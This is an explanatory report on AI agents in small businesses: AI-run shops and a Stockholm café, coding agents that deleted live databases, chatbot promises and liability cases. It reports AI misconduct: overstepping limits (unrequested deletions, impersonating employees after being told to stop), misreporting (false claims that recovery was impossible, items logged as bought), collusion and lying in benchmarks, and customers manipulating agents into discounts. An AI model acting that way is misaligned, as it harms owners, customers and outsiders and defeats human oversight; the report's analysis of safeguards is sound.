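In phase two the agents also came close to breaking the law. A product engineer asked whether Claudius would agree now on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Seymour Cash called the idea brilliant and proposed fixing a price of $0.65 a pound for 400 pounds. The engineer would buy his onions elsewhere, and whoever gained from the change in price would pay the other the difference. Another employee told the agents that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, bans such contracts, and Seymour Cash cancelled the deal.

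The Act is aimed at contracts made on a commodity exchange or under its rules, so it is debatable whether it covered a private bet worth $260. The agents readily accepted both the idea and the later correction. As far as Anthropic reports, they did not check the law before making the offer or check the objection afterwards.

Claudius made a second, clearer mistake after an employee reported that people were taking items without paying. It first proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, although nobody knew who they were. It then asked the employee to become its security officer and offered $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage of $16.50. A colleague pointed out that the wage was too low and that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. Claudius replied that the chief executive, Seymour Cash, would have had to approve the hire anyway. Given how Seymour Cash handled other requests,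 that approval may not have been much of a safeguard.

In both cases, a colleague who knew the law caught the mistake while following a shared Slack channel. Most shops have nobody monitoring the agent's conversations this way. A customer usually deals with the agent in private and has little reason to object if it offers him something it shouldn't, while a job applicant who is offered too little may not know the minimum wage.

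Andon Labs had a more dependable check on purchases. At one of its vending machines, people created Slack profiles that looked exactly like an employee's and persuaded the agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. The company lost nothing, because a person still had to place every order. Human review also stopped an email in which an agent asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) about licensing its algorithms, after a customer had pretended to have a million dollars to spend on them. Neither check required the reviewer to know any law or to be watching at the right moment, because the request could not go further until a person acted.

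### A café in Stockholm

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona, which had to deal with fresh food. Mona set up electricity and internet, obtained permits and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also hired the baristas and, unlike Luna at Andon Market, stated in the first line of the job advertisement that an AI was doing the hiring.

*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how its AI agent, Mona, mishandled ordering in the first weeks. Mona bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and when the baristas said they couldn't cook them, it suggested a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. Because fresh tomatoes were spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas put its stranger purchases, including 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves, on a shelf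 for customers to see.

Mona also ordered too late or too often. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to use an expensive grocery delivery service instead. One of those deliveries came at 5 a.m., and a barista had to come in on his day off. In one 48-hour period, Mona placed ten separate orders with one supplier of disposables and spent $106 on delivery fees.

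Hanna Petersson, who works on Andon Labs' technical staff, blamed the context window, explaining that Mona forgets past orders once they have dropped out of it (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). That would explain the repeat orders but hardly the eggs, since avoiding that mistake required knowing what was in the kitchen. The remedy for the repeat orders is a program that shows the model current stock and open orders every time it is about to buy, the same fix that helped Claudius.

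Upgrading an agent's model can change how it treats employees without making it less forgetful. By June, Andon Labs had moved Mona from Google's Gemini to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports barista Kajetan Grzelczak's account that Mona used to be relaxed but now checked supplies down to the box. It also asked why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns, when the shop had none that day because Mona hadn't ordered any. It had also booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff.

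In June, a screen on the café's wall showed 18,486 kronor left from an initial 300,000, although The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026) had reported that much of the early spending went on one-time set-up costs. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, wrote in November that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days the fees for running the model equal or exceed the takings. No manager could make a profit from ten sales a day, so the losses reflect the lack of customers as much as Mona's purchasing. The fees are still a risk for a small business, because an agent can run them up even when there are no customers.

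The café did pass an inspection by Sweden's labour protection authorities, according to *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The source is Lukas Petersson, the other co-founder, who gave no details of what the inspectors examined. Andon Labs is the baristas' legal employer, so the inspectors may have found a fairly ordinary employer that gave instructions in an unusual way. The inspection took place within about two months of the opening. The result suggests that using an AI manager does not in itself breach Swedish labour rules, but it doesn't show that Mona's rosters and early calls would pass a closer inspection.

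### Time taken from outsiders

Suppliers and officials also had to deal with Mona's mistakes. When it got an order wrong, it often sent the supplier several emails with the subject line "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change the order. It applied to the police for permission to put tables outside and enclosed its own sketch of the street, which it had never seen. The police sent the application back for revision, and Mona eventually got the permit. The online form did not ask for BankID, the electronic identification that Swedes use for official business, so no person had to sign in to submit the application.

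Mona also wrote to the alcohol licensing department under an Andon Labs employee's name, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. The company told it to stop, but it did it again under another employee's name. Mail software that added a fixed sender name and signature would have made this much harder.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes a widely read AI blog, objects that such experiments "steal time from people" who never agreed to take part. In an earlier experiment, an agent sent the programmer Rob Pike an unwanted thank-you email. Willison considers the café experiment worse because suppliers and police had to do actual work. He wants experimenters to have a person approve any outgoing action that affects others.

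Andon Labs does not appear to have answered him directly. It argues more generally that AI will be a large part of the job market and that somebody should find the problems first. Hanna Petersson told AFP that the company wants to see what ethical questions arise when an AI employs people (The Express Tribune, 2026). The company has also called the café a controlled environment for exposing failures before agents operate without oversight.

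That explains why the test is useful, but not why the police should be involved without their consent. An environment that includes a licensing department is also not very controlled. In the test's defense, people opening their first café also send in poor sketches and change their orders, suppliers and officials expect some of this, and the burden on each of them was small. But a person has to spend her own time writing a needless email, which limits how many she sends. An agent can send dozens with almost no effort from its owner, and each recipient still has to read them.

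Andon Labs had itself used the kind of human review Willison proposes. A reviewer stopped the email to MIT in 2025, and the company wrote then that it would keep people involved in high-stakes actions until it was sure of its controls. By the following spring, Mona's emergency emails and the sketch were reaching outsiders. A small business has a selfish reason to be stricter, since it has to keep dealing with the same wholesaler and licensing office. An owner could let routine orders through and hold for review anything addressed to an authority, any cancellation, and any first message to a new contact.

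### How newer models do

The office shop of 2025 is a poor guide to what agents can do now. Lukas Petersson said in June 2026 that the vending machine at Anthropic had done so well after six months that it became "a bit boring", and that he no longer thought people could do much better. He is not a neutral judge, but his account fits what Anthropic reported in December.

Newer agents also seem harder to fool, though not necessarily better organized. Before Petersson's talk, about 25 Fortune journalists tested an agent called Vendo, which had to buy supplies for a conference. It rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper, a trick similar to the one that had worked for the MacBooks. But it then lost track of several orders while handling dozens of simultaneous requests, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before. Vendo also refused when a journalist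 told it to shut down and hand control to a person. That was arguably correct, since the journalist did not own it, but an owner should be able to switch off her agent even if it refuses.

Simulations allow a fairer comparison between models. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes an Andon Labs test of the same name, in which a model runs a vending business for a simulated year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000.

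The latest published result comes from a version in which several models compete. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance in August, $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. That is less than a fifth of the human estimate, but the estimate is for a business without rivals, and competition pushes prices down. Developers have released stronger models since then, so the gap is probably smaller now. A simulated year is also easier than a real one in some respects, since no one has to be present to receive deliveries.

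Claudius lost money by being too kind to customers, whereas some recent models try to make money at other people's expense. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper competing quote and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. It was also the only one of three competing models to propose fixing prices, and it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. In the August test, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it.

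The benchmark instructs the model to do whatever it takes to maximize its bank balance, which encourages this behaviour. A shop owner would probably write more careful instructions, but the brief at Andon Market was only to "make a profit" within a spending limit. Agreeing prices with a competitor is illegal in the United States and the European Union, even for small firms. An owner who watches only the bank balance would notice tungsten cubes selling below cost much sooner than a price agreement, because the agreement would raise the balance.

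## When an agent deletes a company's records

The shop agents mostly lost money, but an agent with access to a firm's records can destroy the bookings, customer lists and accounts the firm needs to open the next morning. This happened on Friday 24 April 2026 to PocketOS, a small company that provides software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles.

Its founder, Jer Crane, published a long statement the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the other side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, which hosted the database. They agree on which command deleted the data but disagree about why the deletion was possible.

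### Nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

The agent was part of Cursor, a program for writing code, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system where programmers try out changes before customers see them. Some login details did not match, and the agent set out to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage space on Railway's computers that holds a database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. Crane describes what followed:

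1. To give Railway commands, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web addresses.
2. It sent Railway a single request containing the token, the command to delete and the volume's identification number.
3. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.
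4. The volume held the live database with the customers' reservations, and the recent backups disappeared with it.

The deletion took nine seconds. Within ten minutes Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X, and Cooper replied that this should not be possible. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the day helping his customers rebuild the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest.

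PocketOS had its data back by Sunday. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), Crane and Cooper both say that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact. PocketOS was without its records for more than a day, so most of that time was spent reaching someone who knew that another copy existed.

### Instructions and permissions

An instruction is text that tells the agent not to do something, while a permission is a setting in another program that determines whether the action can go through. "Never refund more than $50" in an agent's standing notes is an instruction, and a $50 refund limit set in the payment account is a permission. If the model misreads or loses the instruction, the payment account still rejects a larger refund.

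PocketOS relied on instructions in a rules file, which told the agent, with an expletive, never to guess and forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Crane later went through the file on camera for a software company that sells controls for AI agents. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* says the file directly banned destructive commands.

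When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. If that is true, even a clear rule against deleting customer data might have failed, because the agent did not connect the volume with customer data. The rule about git did not literally apply, because git is a tool for tracking versions of code and the agent deleted the volume through Railway. A sensible employee would have understood the rule's purpose, and models often do too, but nobody can write a rule for every command an agent might find.

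Crane calls the agent's explanation a confession and treats it as proof that the agent knowingly broke its rules. The explanation is weaker evidence than that, for the same reason that Luna's explanations of its own behaviour at Andon Market are. The request that reached Railway and the token in the unrelated file are facts, but the agent's account of guessing about staging is only a plausible explanation that fits them.

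Crane had also believed that the token's limited permissions protected him. He says he would never have stored the token if he had known it could delete databases, and that every Railway token gives full control. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including one limited to a single environment, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

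Abdelwahab is right that Railway let customers limit a token to one environment. But Railway's *Public API* still lists tokens by account, workspace or environment, with none that can only change web addresses. A token that changes a live service's addresses has to work in the live environment, so even the narrowest one might have let the agent delete the live database. It would have been safer for Crane to keep the token where the agent could not read it, or to change the addresses by hand.

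In May 2026, Cursor's *Agent Security* stated that commands of this kind needed the user's approval by default, but that the user could turn approval off. Crane's statement doesn't specify which setting PocketOS used. If approval was off, PocketOS had given up its best protection, which was the chance for a person to review the command before it ran. If approval was on, either someone approved the deletion without recognizing it or the safeguard failed. A failure is possible, since Crane cites a bug in another Cursor safeguard that Cursor acknowledged in December 2025. How much blame Cursor deserves depends largely on which setting PocketOS used.

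### Where the backups were

Crane had backups, but Railway's system tied them to the volume they backed up, and its documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Another customer had raised this danger about a year earlier, in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)* (tlonny), after noticing how easily someone clearing test data could wipe the live volume by mistake. American Legal Blogger (2026) argues that a copy deleted in the same action as the original is not a real backup.

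PocketOS got its records back from a second set of copies that Railway keeps at another site in case of fire or hardware failure. Abdelwahab says Railway makes these copies for every customer, and that the deletion only made the ordinary backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Crane could not have known this. Ten days before the deletion, a customer who had overwritten three months of data asked whether Railway held any copy of its own, and Railway's support bot answered that it had none beyond the backups customers set up themselves (*Volume accidentally overwritten*, mihaelgirotto01-ai, 2026). In September the bot turned down another customer, whose database tables had become empty (*Volume data loss*, pernorrgren).

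Those two customers had overwritten or emptied their databases, whereas PocketOS lost a whole volume, which may explain the different outcomes. PocketOS also had the chief executive's attention and a post that millions of people had seen, neither of which a small firm can count on.

Railway's guide, *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, now says that if customers delete a project or volume, only copies they have exported themselves will survive. It suggests a program that exports one every night. At the guide's storage price of $0.015 per gigabyte a month, thirty nightly copies of a two-gigabyte database would cost about 90 cents a month. The guide's example stores the copies in the same Railway project as the database, which seems a poor choice after April, because an agent with an account-wide token might be able to delete both. The guide also allows storage with another company, which protects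 the copies better as long as the agent has no password for it.

The guide also recommends a practice restoration, in which the owner loads a copy into a spare database and notes how long it took and how old the data was. If Crane had done this in March, he would have learned that the data in his copy was three months old while he still had time to do something about it.

### The agent that said recovery was impossible

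Nine months earlier, Jason Lemkin had lost a live database in a similar way. He runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, and was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds software from plain-language requests. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was to change nothing. According to SFist (2025), the agent also had instructions to show him all proposed changes first. On the ninth day he found that it had deleted the data anyway. Dhaka Stream reports that the lost records covered 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. The freeze was evidently only an instruction, since the agent could still write to the live database.

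The agent then told Lemkin that he could not undo the deletion, and he seems to have believed it at first. But The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback function that reversed database changes. Vanlightly reports in *Remediation* that Lemkin eventually tried the rollback against the agent's advice and got his data back.

Lemkin also accused the agent of fabricating reports and user data to hide the damage. Intent is hard to establish in a language model, but the false statement about recovery was harmful whatever caused it. It could have led someone to start rebuilding the database by hand, or to let the agent make "repairs" that destroyed what was left. After a deletion, an owner should disconnect the agent, leave everything as it is and call the vendor.

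### Who paid, and what the vendors changed

Crane dealt with the customers, rental firms whose bookings were missing. The firms did emergency work by hand on a Saturday and had to face the people at the counter. None of them had chosen the agent or had any means of overseeing it. A small firm can therefore be harmed by an agent it doesn't use. A rental office that printed or exported the next few days' bookings every evening could have kept handing over cars.

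Some of the newest customers were still paying for accounts that were missing from the restored database. Crane expected sorting this out to take weeks, though the full recovery probably shortened the job. He wrote that he had contacted lawyers. Neither he nor Railway mentioned compensation in their statements, and standard terms usually limit what vendors owe.

Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a token that gave it full access, but he also said the request had reached an old part of the system that lacked the usual delay on deletions, which amounts to admitting a design fault. People who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, the website where customers manage their accounts, already had 48 hours to change their minds. Deletions requested by programs had no such delay until Railway added one that week, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). Cursor has also changed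 its controls, according to its *Run Modes* page, which doesn't link the changes to PocketOS.

| Risk | In April 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| A program deletes a volume | Immediate | The customer has 48 hours to undo it |
| Backups of a deleted volume | Disappeared from the dashboard at once | Railway delays their deletion as well |
| Someone wipes a volume but keeps it | Its backups go too | Unchanged |
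| Cursor's agent reads files outside its project | No approval needed | Still the default, but since October users can require approval |
| Cursor's agent runs a risky command | The user approves it, unless approval is off | Under the recommended setting, another AI model checks it first |

The last change gives the user less work but also less say in the decision. Under the new recommended setting, Cursor first tries to run a command in a sandbox, a closed-off area with limited access to files and the internet. Railway's address is not on the default list of permitted sites, so the request that deleted PocketOS's volume should fail there. The agent may then try again outside the sandbox, where a small AI model reviews the command before it runs. If the model rejects the command, the agent can try another approach or ask the user. If the model wrongly approves it, the command runs without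 the user being asked. Cursor warns that the reviewing model makes mistakes.

### Ordinary carelessness, with an agent added

Many programmers had little sympathy for Crane. Rentier Digital's *An AI Deleted His Database in 9 Seconds* argues that he skipped precautions that have been standard for 30 years, and that no serious team would give a newly hired developer such power. The essay on longform.social similarly argues that a company should design its systems so that no single person or program can destroy the business.

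Good evidence supports this view. The customer who worried about the backups in 2025 had his own mistakes in mind. Two weeks after the PocketOS deletion, another customer wrote that he had accidentally replaced his live volume and lost all his data, and he did not mention an agent (*Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create, 2026). A token limited to staging, a backup held elsewhere and a delay on deletion would have protected PocketOS from a tired employee's mistake as well as they would have from an agent's.

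But a tired employee with a login problem in a test system would probably not search unrelated files for a password, find one meant for web addresses and try it on the storage. For years Crane's forgotten token would have been fairly safe, because no one had a reason to look for it. An agent can search every file it has access to in seconds and try whatever it finds. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion of the case similarly wrote that vendors could once assume that anyone sending a deletion command through an API understood the consequences.

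The deletion took nine seconds, which left no time to intervene, so review after action could only have shown Crane what he had lost. Abdelwahab adds that a person who notices a mistake usually stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to carry on and may make things worse. His company has an interest in blaming the agent, but Lemkin's experience supports his claim.

Such accidents still happen with newer models. In July 2026 the Russian site SecurityLab reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells security software, and its count doesn't show how often agents work without accidents, so the rate could still be low.

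Ordinary carelessness made the deletion possible, and the agent carried it out that Friday. The old precautions would have worked against both, but with an agent they have to cover every password it can reach, including the ones the owner has forgotten.

For a shop, the equivalent of Crane's token is usually the owner's own login. If she connects an agent to her booking system by signing in as herself, the agent can delete anything she can, even if she only wanted it to answer enquiries. A separate login that can add and change bookings but not delete them removes that danger, if the vendor offers one. The agent could still overwrite a good booking with a wrong one, so she also needs a copy of the bookings that it cannot change or delete.

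## Promises an agent makes to customers

Railway's system could have blocked the command that deleted PocketOS's records. Few small businesses have a similar check on what an agent writes to customers, and a promise can cost money as soon as a customer relies on it. The law on such promises is more settled than the law on AI managers, because businesses were making promises through clerks, price lists and vending machines long before chatbots.

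### A bereavement fare

The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. A chatbot there told Moffatt that the airline offered reduced bereavement fares and that passengers who had "already travelled" could claim the reduction by sending in a form within 90 days of the ticket date. The words "bereavement fares" in its reply linked to another page of the website, which stated that the airline did not accept such requests after travel.

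Moffatt paid 1,640.36 Canadian dollars for the flights there and back. An employee had said by phone that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. Moffatt applied for the refund six days after the first booking. In February an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the link, and the airline did not pay the refund.

The tribunal treated this as a claim of negligent misrepresentation, the civil wrong of carelessly making a false statement that someone relies on. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that Moffatt had proved all five elements.

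| Element | Finding |
|---|---|
| The business owed the customer a duty of care | It did, because it was selling a service to a consumer |
| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The airline's own page contradicted the chatbot |
| The business made it negligently | Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
| The customer reasonably relied on it | Customers have no reason to know which part of a website is right |
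| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare |

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He answered that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for all of it. The separate entity was Rivers's interpretation of the airline's argument, though many later accounts, including Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, present it as the argument itself. What the airline actually argued was even odder, since it would also have excused the airline from liability for what its human staff told customers.

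The airline might have done better with more evidence. It told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, which made it hard to show that it had taken care. It also relied on terms in its contract without supplying a copy. A business that had tested its agent and kept the results would have some evidence of care to present.

Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, for a total of $812.02. The damages should probably have been $20 higher, because two of the sums in the decision are each wrong by $10 against the passenger.

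### How much the decision counts

The tribunal that decided Moffatt's case against Air Canada handles small claims. Business Law Today points out that its ruling is not a court decision, and no court has to follow it. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and there was no oral hearing. In a message to fellow academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024) called the ruling "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis, but he expected many similar cases.

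Courts with more authority have since reached similar results. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a ruling by Germany's Higher Regional Court of Hamm against a medical practice whose website chatbot had made misleading commercial claims to consumers. The court rejected the practice's argument that the chatbot was a third party. This ruling is more useful to a small organization than the Canadian one because it comes from a much higher court and the defendant was a doctors' practice.

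A Munich court ruled the same way in June 2026 in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, which had falsely linked two publishers to scams. According to Heaton (2026), in *You can't blame the AI*, Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court still held that the summaries were Google's own statements.

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China decided differently in January 2026. Sixth Tone reports that a man named Liang asked an AI system about a university, and the system invented a campus. When he proved it wrong, it offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) in compensation and suggested that he sue. Liang sued for nearly 10,000 yuan and lost. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the court held that the promise did not express the company's intent and that AI cannot act as an agent or representative.

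The facts account for much of the difference. The defendant had developed a general AI system and had no connection with the university. Hardly anyone would mistake such an offer for company policy. A shop's agent, by contrast, talks about the shop's own goods and prices. Still, the court's reasoning is broad enough that a Chinese shop might try to use it.

### A login rule that did not exist

In April 2025, an AI support agent at the company behind Cursor, the coding program that PocketOS used, told a customer about a rule that did not exist. Customers had found that the program logged them out when they switched computers. When one wrote to support, the agent replied as "Sam" that Cursor was designed for "one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to eWeek. The email did not disclose that Sam was an AI agent.

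Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, writes that the story spread quickly among developers and that some users reported cancelling their subscriptions, though she doesn't say how many. Michael Truell, a co-founder, wrote on Reddit that the company had no such policy and apologized. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, citing The Register, reports that the actual cause was a software fault that appeared on slow connections. Truell added that the company had refunded the developer who raised the problem and now labelled AI replies to support emails.

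Cursor continued to use automated support. By December, AI was handling about 80% of its own employees' support tickets, according to Truell (reported in Nolan, 2025, *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*). Mistakes on those tickets stay inside the company.

The "written by AI" label addresses the complaint that a machine had posed as a person, but it doesn't make the answers more accurate. A customer who sees it above a false rule may be more suspicious but still can't check the rule. An owner can do more by having the agent quote the relevant passage from her published terms, and pass the question to her if there isn't one. Under that arrangement, "Sam" would have had to pass the question on, because there was no passage to quote.

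An owner is much less likely to notice when an agent wrongly denies customers something, as Cursor's did, than when it promises them too much, as Air Canada's chatbot did. A customer who was promised too much comes back to claim it, while one who is wrongly told he can't return a faulty kettle may just shop elsewhere. Cursor found out within days because its customers were programmers who compared their experiences in public.

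### When a message becomes a contract

A business accused of negligent misrepresentation can argue in its defense that it took reasonable care. But if the agent's message formed a contract, the business has to deliver what it promised or pay compensation, however careful it was.

In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 covers contracts made by software. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer. Section 14, as enacted in Massachusetts (Massachusetts General Court, *Section 14*), allows a contract between a person and an "electronic agent", or between two electronic agents, "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The term covers ordinary automated checkouts as well as AI agents. An owner therefore can't escape a sale by proving that she didn't know about it, since her decision to set up and use the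 program establishes her intention.

Ordinary contract law, not Section 14, determines whether a particular message was an offer, and much depends on what the customer could reasonably believe. For human staff, the relevant rule is apparent authority. If a business puts someone behind the counter, customers may assume that he can quote prices, even if the manager has privately told him not to. Hinojosa argues that courts should apply the same rule to chatbots, because customers cannot see what the business has authorized. Shumaker's *9 Insidious Ways that AI Agents Increase Your Risk* similarly warns that internal instructions may not protect a company. A standing instruction such as "Never offer more than 10% off" may therefore do little to protect a business whose agent offers a customer 30%.

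Strictly, apparent authority requires a legal agent, and software is not one. McDermott Will & Emery's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) reaches nearly the same result as apparent authority would, using the example of a dog that buys beer for its owner. When the dog starts making trips nobody asked for, the owner still has to pay, because the dog is his instrument for making contracts. On this view, a chatbot can bind a business if customers reasonably understand that the business has authorized it to make deals.

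This gives the owner some influence over the outcome. A chat window headed "Track your parcel" gives customers little reason to think that the agent can set prices, whereas "Get a quote" strongly suggests that it can. Hinojosa thinks courts should disregard standard disclaimers, and the Munich ruling suggests that a general warning about AI errors won't help much. A line beside each quote stating that no price is final until confirmed at checkout is more likely to work, because it tells the customer what the agent cannot do.

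### An espresso machine for $190

A business can sometimes get out of a contract by showing that the price was a mistake. American courts generally allow this if the customer had reason to know of the mistake, unless the business had taken on the risk of it. English courts usually require that the customer actually knew.

Suppose a shop bought a used espresso machine for $1,200 and plans to sell it for its market value of $1,900. The shop's agent drops a digit and offers it to a customer for $190. The customer accepts, and the agent confirms the sale.

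| What the customer knew when he accepted | Likely outcome |
|---|---|
| An hour earlier he had seen the machine on the shop's website for $1,900 | No binding sale |
| He runs a café and knows roughly what such machines cost | Probably no binding sale in the United States; in England the owner would have to prove that he realized it was a mistake |
| He had never bought one, had seen small machines for about $200, and the agent told him this was a clearance offer | Probably a binding sale |
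| The same, but a friend told him the true value the next day | Still probably binding, because he learned it too late to matter |

If the sale is binding, the owner can deliver the machine for $1,010 less than she paid for it, or she can refuse and may owe the customer $1,710, the difference between the agreed price and the machine's value. The agent's remark about a clearance could decide the case because it makes the customer's belief in the price more reasonable. A language model that has the price wrong can easily invent an explanation like this.

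The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act treats customers' mistakes more leniently than those of businesses. An individual who orders 100 bags of coffee from an electronic agent when he meant 10 can usually cancel if the agent gave him no chance to correct the error. He must report the error promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. The shop's terms cannot remove this right. An agent that repeats each order and waits for the customer to confirm it gives him that chance, and may also let an honest customer catch the agent's own mistakes.

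Hinojosa describes a Reddit post about a small British company that faced the issue in February 2026. A customer spent an hour persuading its chatbot to create a discount and keep raising it, much as Anthropic's staff had done with Claudius. When the discount reached 80%, the chatbot produced a coupon code. The checkout rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on an order of more than £8,000 and wrote the code in the comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. The checkout's rejection stopped the discounted sale and was also good evidence that the customer knew the code was invalid, so after an hour of haggling he would have had trouble convincing a court that he thought the discount was genuine.

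Zack Giacomelli, a car owner in Toronto, had a stronger case. He asked a BMW dealership about selling back his 2021 X3, and its chatbot, Quinn, offered $27,162.79. According to The Autopian, he then asked for $28,000, and Quinn replied that this "sounds reasonable" and suggested he come in to "lock in" the deal. An employee later called to withdraw the offer, saying the chatbot had confused the balance of his car loan with the purchase price. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026) reports that the dealership reinstated the original offer after the broadcaster CBC contacted it.

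No court considered the matter. Giacomelli could plausibly have believed that a dealer would offer exactly enough to pay off his loan, so the dealership would have struggled to prove that he knew about the mistake. It might have argued instead that nothing was final until he came in to "lock in" the price. By then the dealership probably had more to gain from the publicity than from making that argument.

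### What a regulator expects

Consumer law can apply even without a contract, and a regulator can act without waiting for a customer to sue. Britain's national consumer and competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, states in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that a business is responsible for an AI agent as it is for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. Some statutes elsewhere go further and expressly bar the defence that the AI acted on its own.

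The CMA's guidance is not legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes, but the consumer law behind it is. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to order compensation and impose fines without going to court, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide turnover or £300,000, whichever is higher, so for most shops the limit is £300,000. Small businesses are not exempt from the rules, though the CMA is unlikely to start with a six-person shop.

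Under the guidance, a business should tell customers they are dealing with AI if knowing this might affect their decisions. It should also train the agent to respect customers' legal rights, such as the right to return faulty goods, and any more generous terms the business offers. A shop owner cannot retrain the model, so she has to write clear instructions, supply the right documents and test the agent's answers. If the agent keeps getting something wrong, she has to correct it quickly.

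Catching errors quickly matters because an agent can repeat them in every conversation. A clerk who misremembers the returns period misleads only the customers he serves, while an agent may mislead every customer until someone notices. Shumaker warns that a mistake repeated this way can lead to a claim of deceptive practices.

The CMA wants a person "actively checking" the agent's decisions. In its examples of refunds and customer enquiries, someone with appropriate experience regularly reviews the exchanges after they happen, although "actively checking" sounds like approving decisions before the agent acts. An owner whose agent answers 40 enquiries a day only has time to review them afterwards. Experience may be harder to find than time, because the reviewer in a small shop is usually the owner, who may not know the rules on online cancellations.

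She could look up the answers to ten common questions about returns, cancellations and prices, then ask the agent the questions before it starts work and again whenever the vendor changes the model. Each week she could read a handful of real conversations, starting with those in which the agent refused a customer's request.

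## Applicants rejected by hiring software: Mobley v. Workday

Rejected job applicants usually get a brief rejection that they can't check against anything, the way a customer can check a shop agent's answer against the shop's published terms. They don't know who else applied or whether a person read their application. Derek Mobley received more than 100 rejections, and in February 2023 he sued Workday, the vendor whose software had handled the applications. No court has found that Workday or any of its customers discriminated against him. But the rulings so far matter to anyone who uses software to sort applicants, because they address whether the vendor can be liable along with the employer.

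### More than a hundred rejections

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) summarizes his account. From 2017 on, he found job postings on sites such as LinkedIn, followed links on the employers' websites to Workday's platform, and submitted his work history and education, including his 1995 graduation from Morehouse. Many employers also required a Workday-branded assessment or personality test. He says people with depression or anxiety are likely to do worse on these tests.

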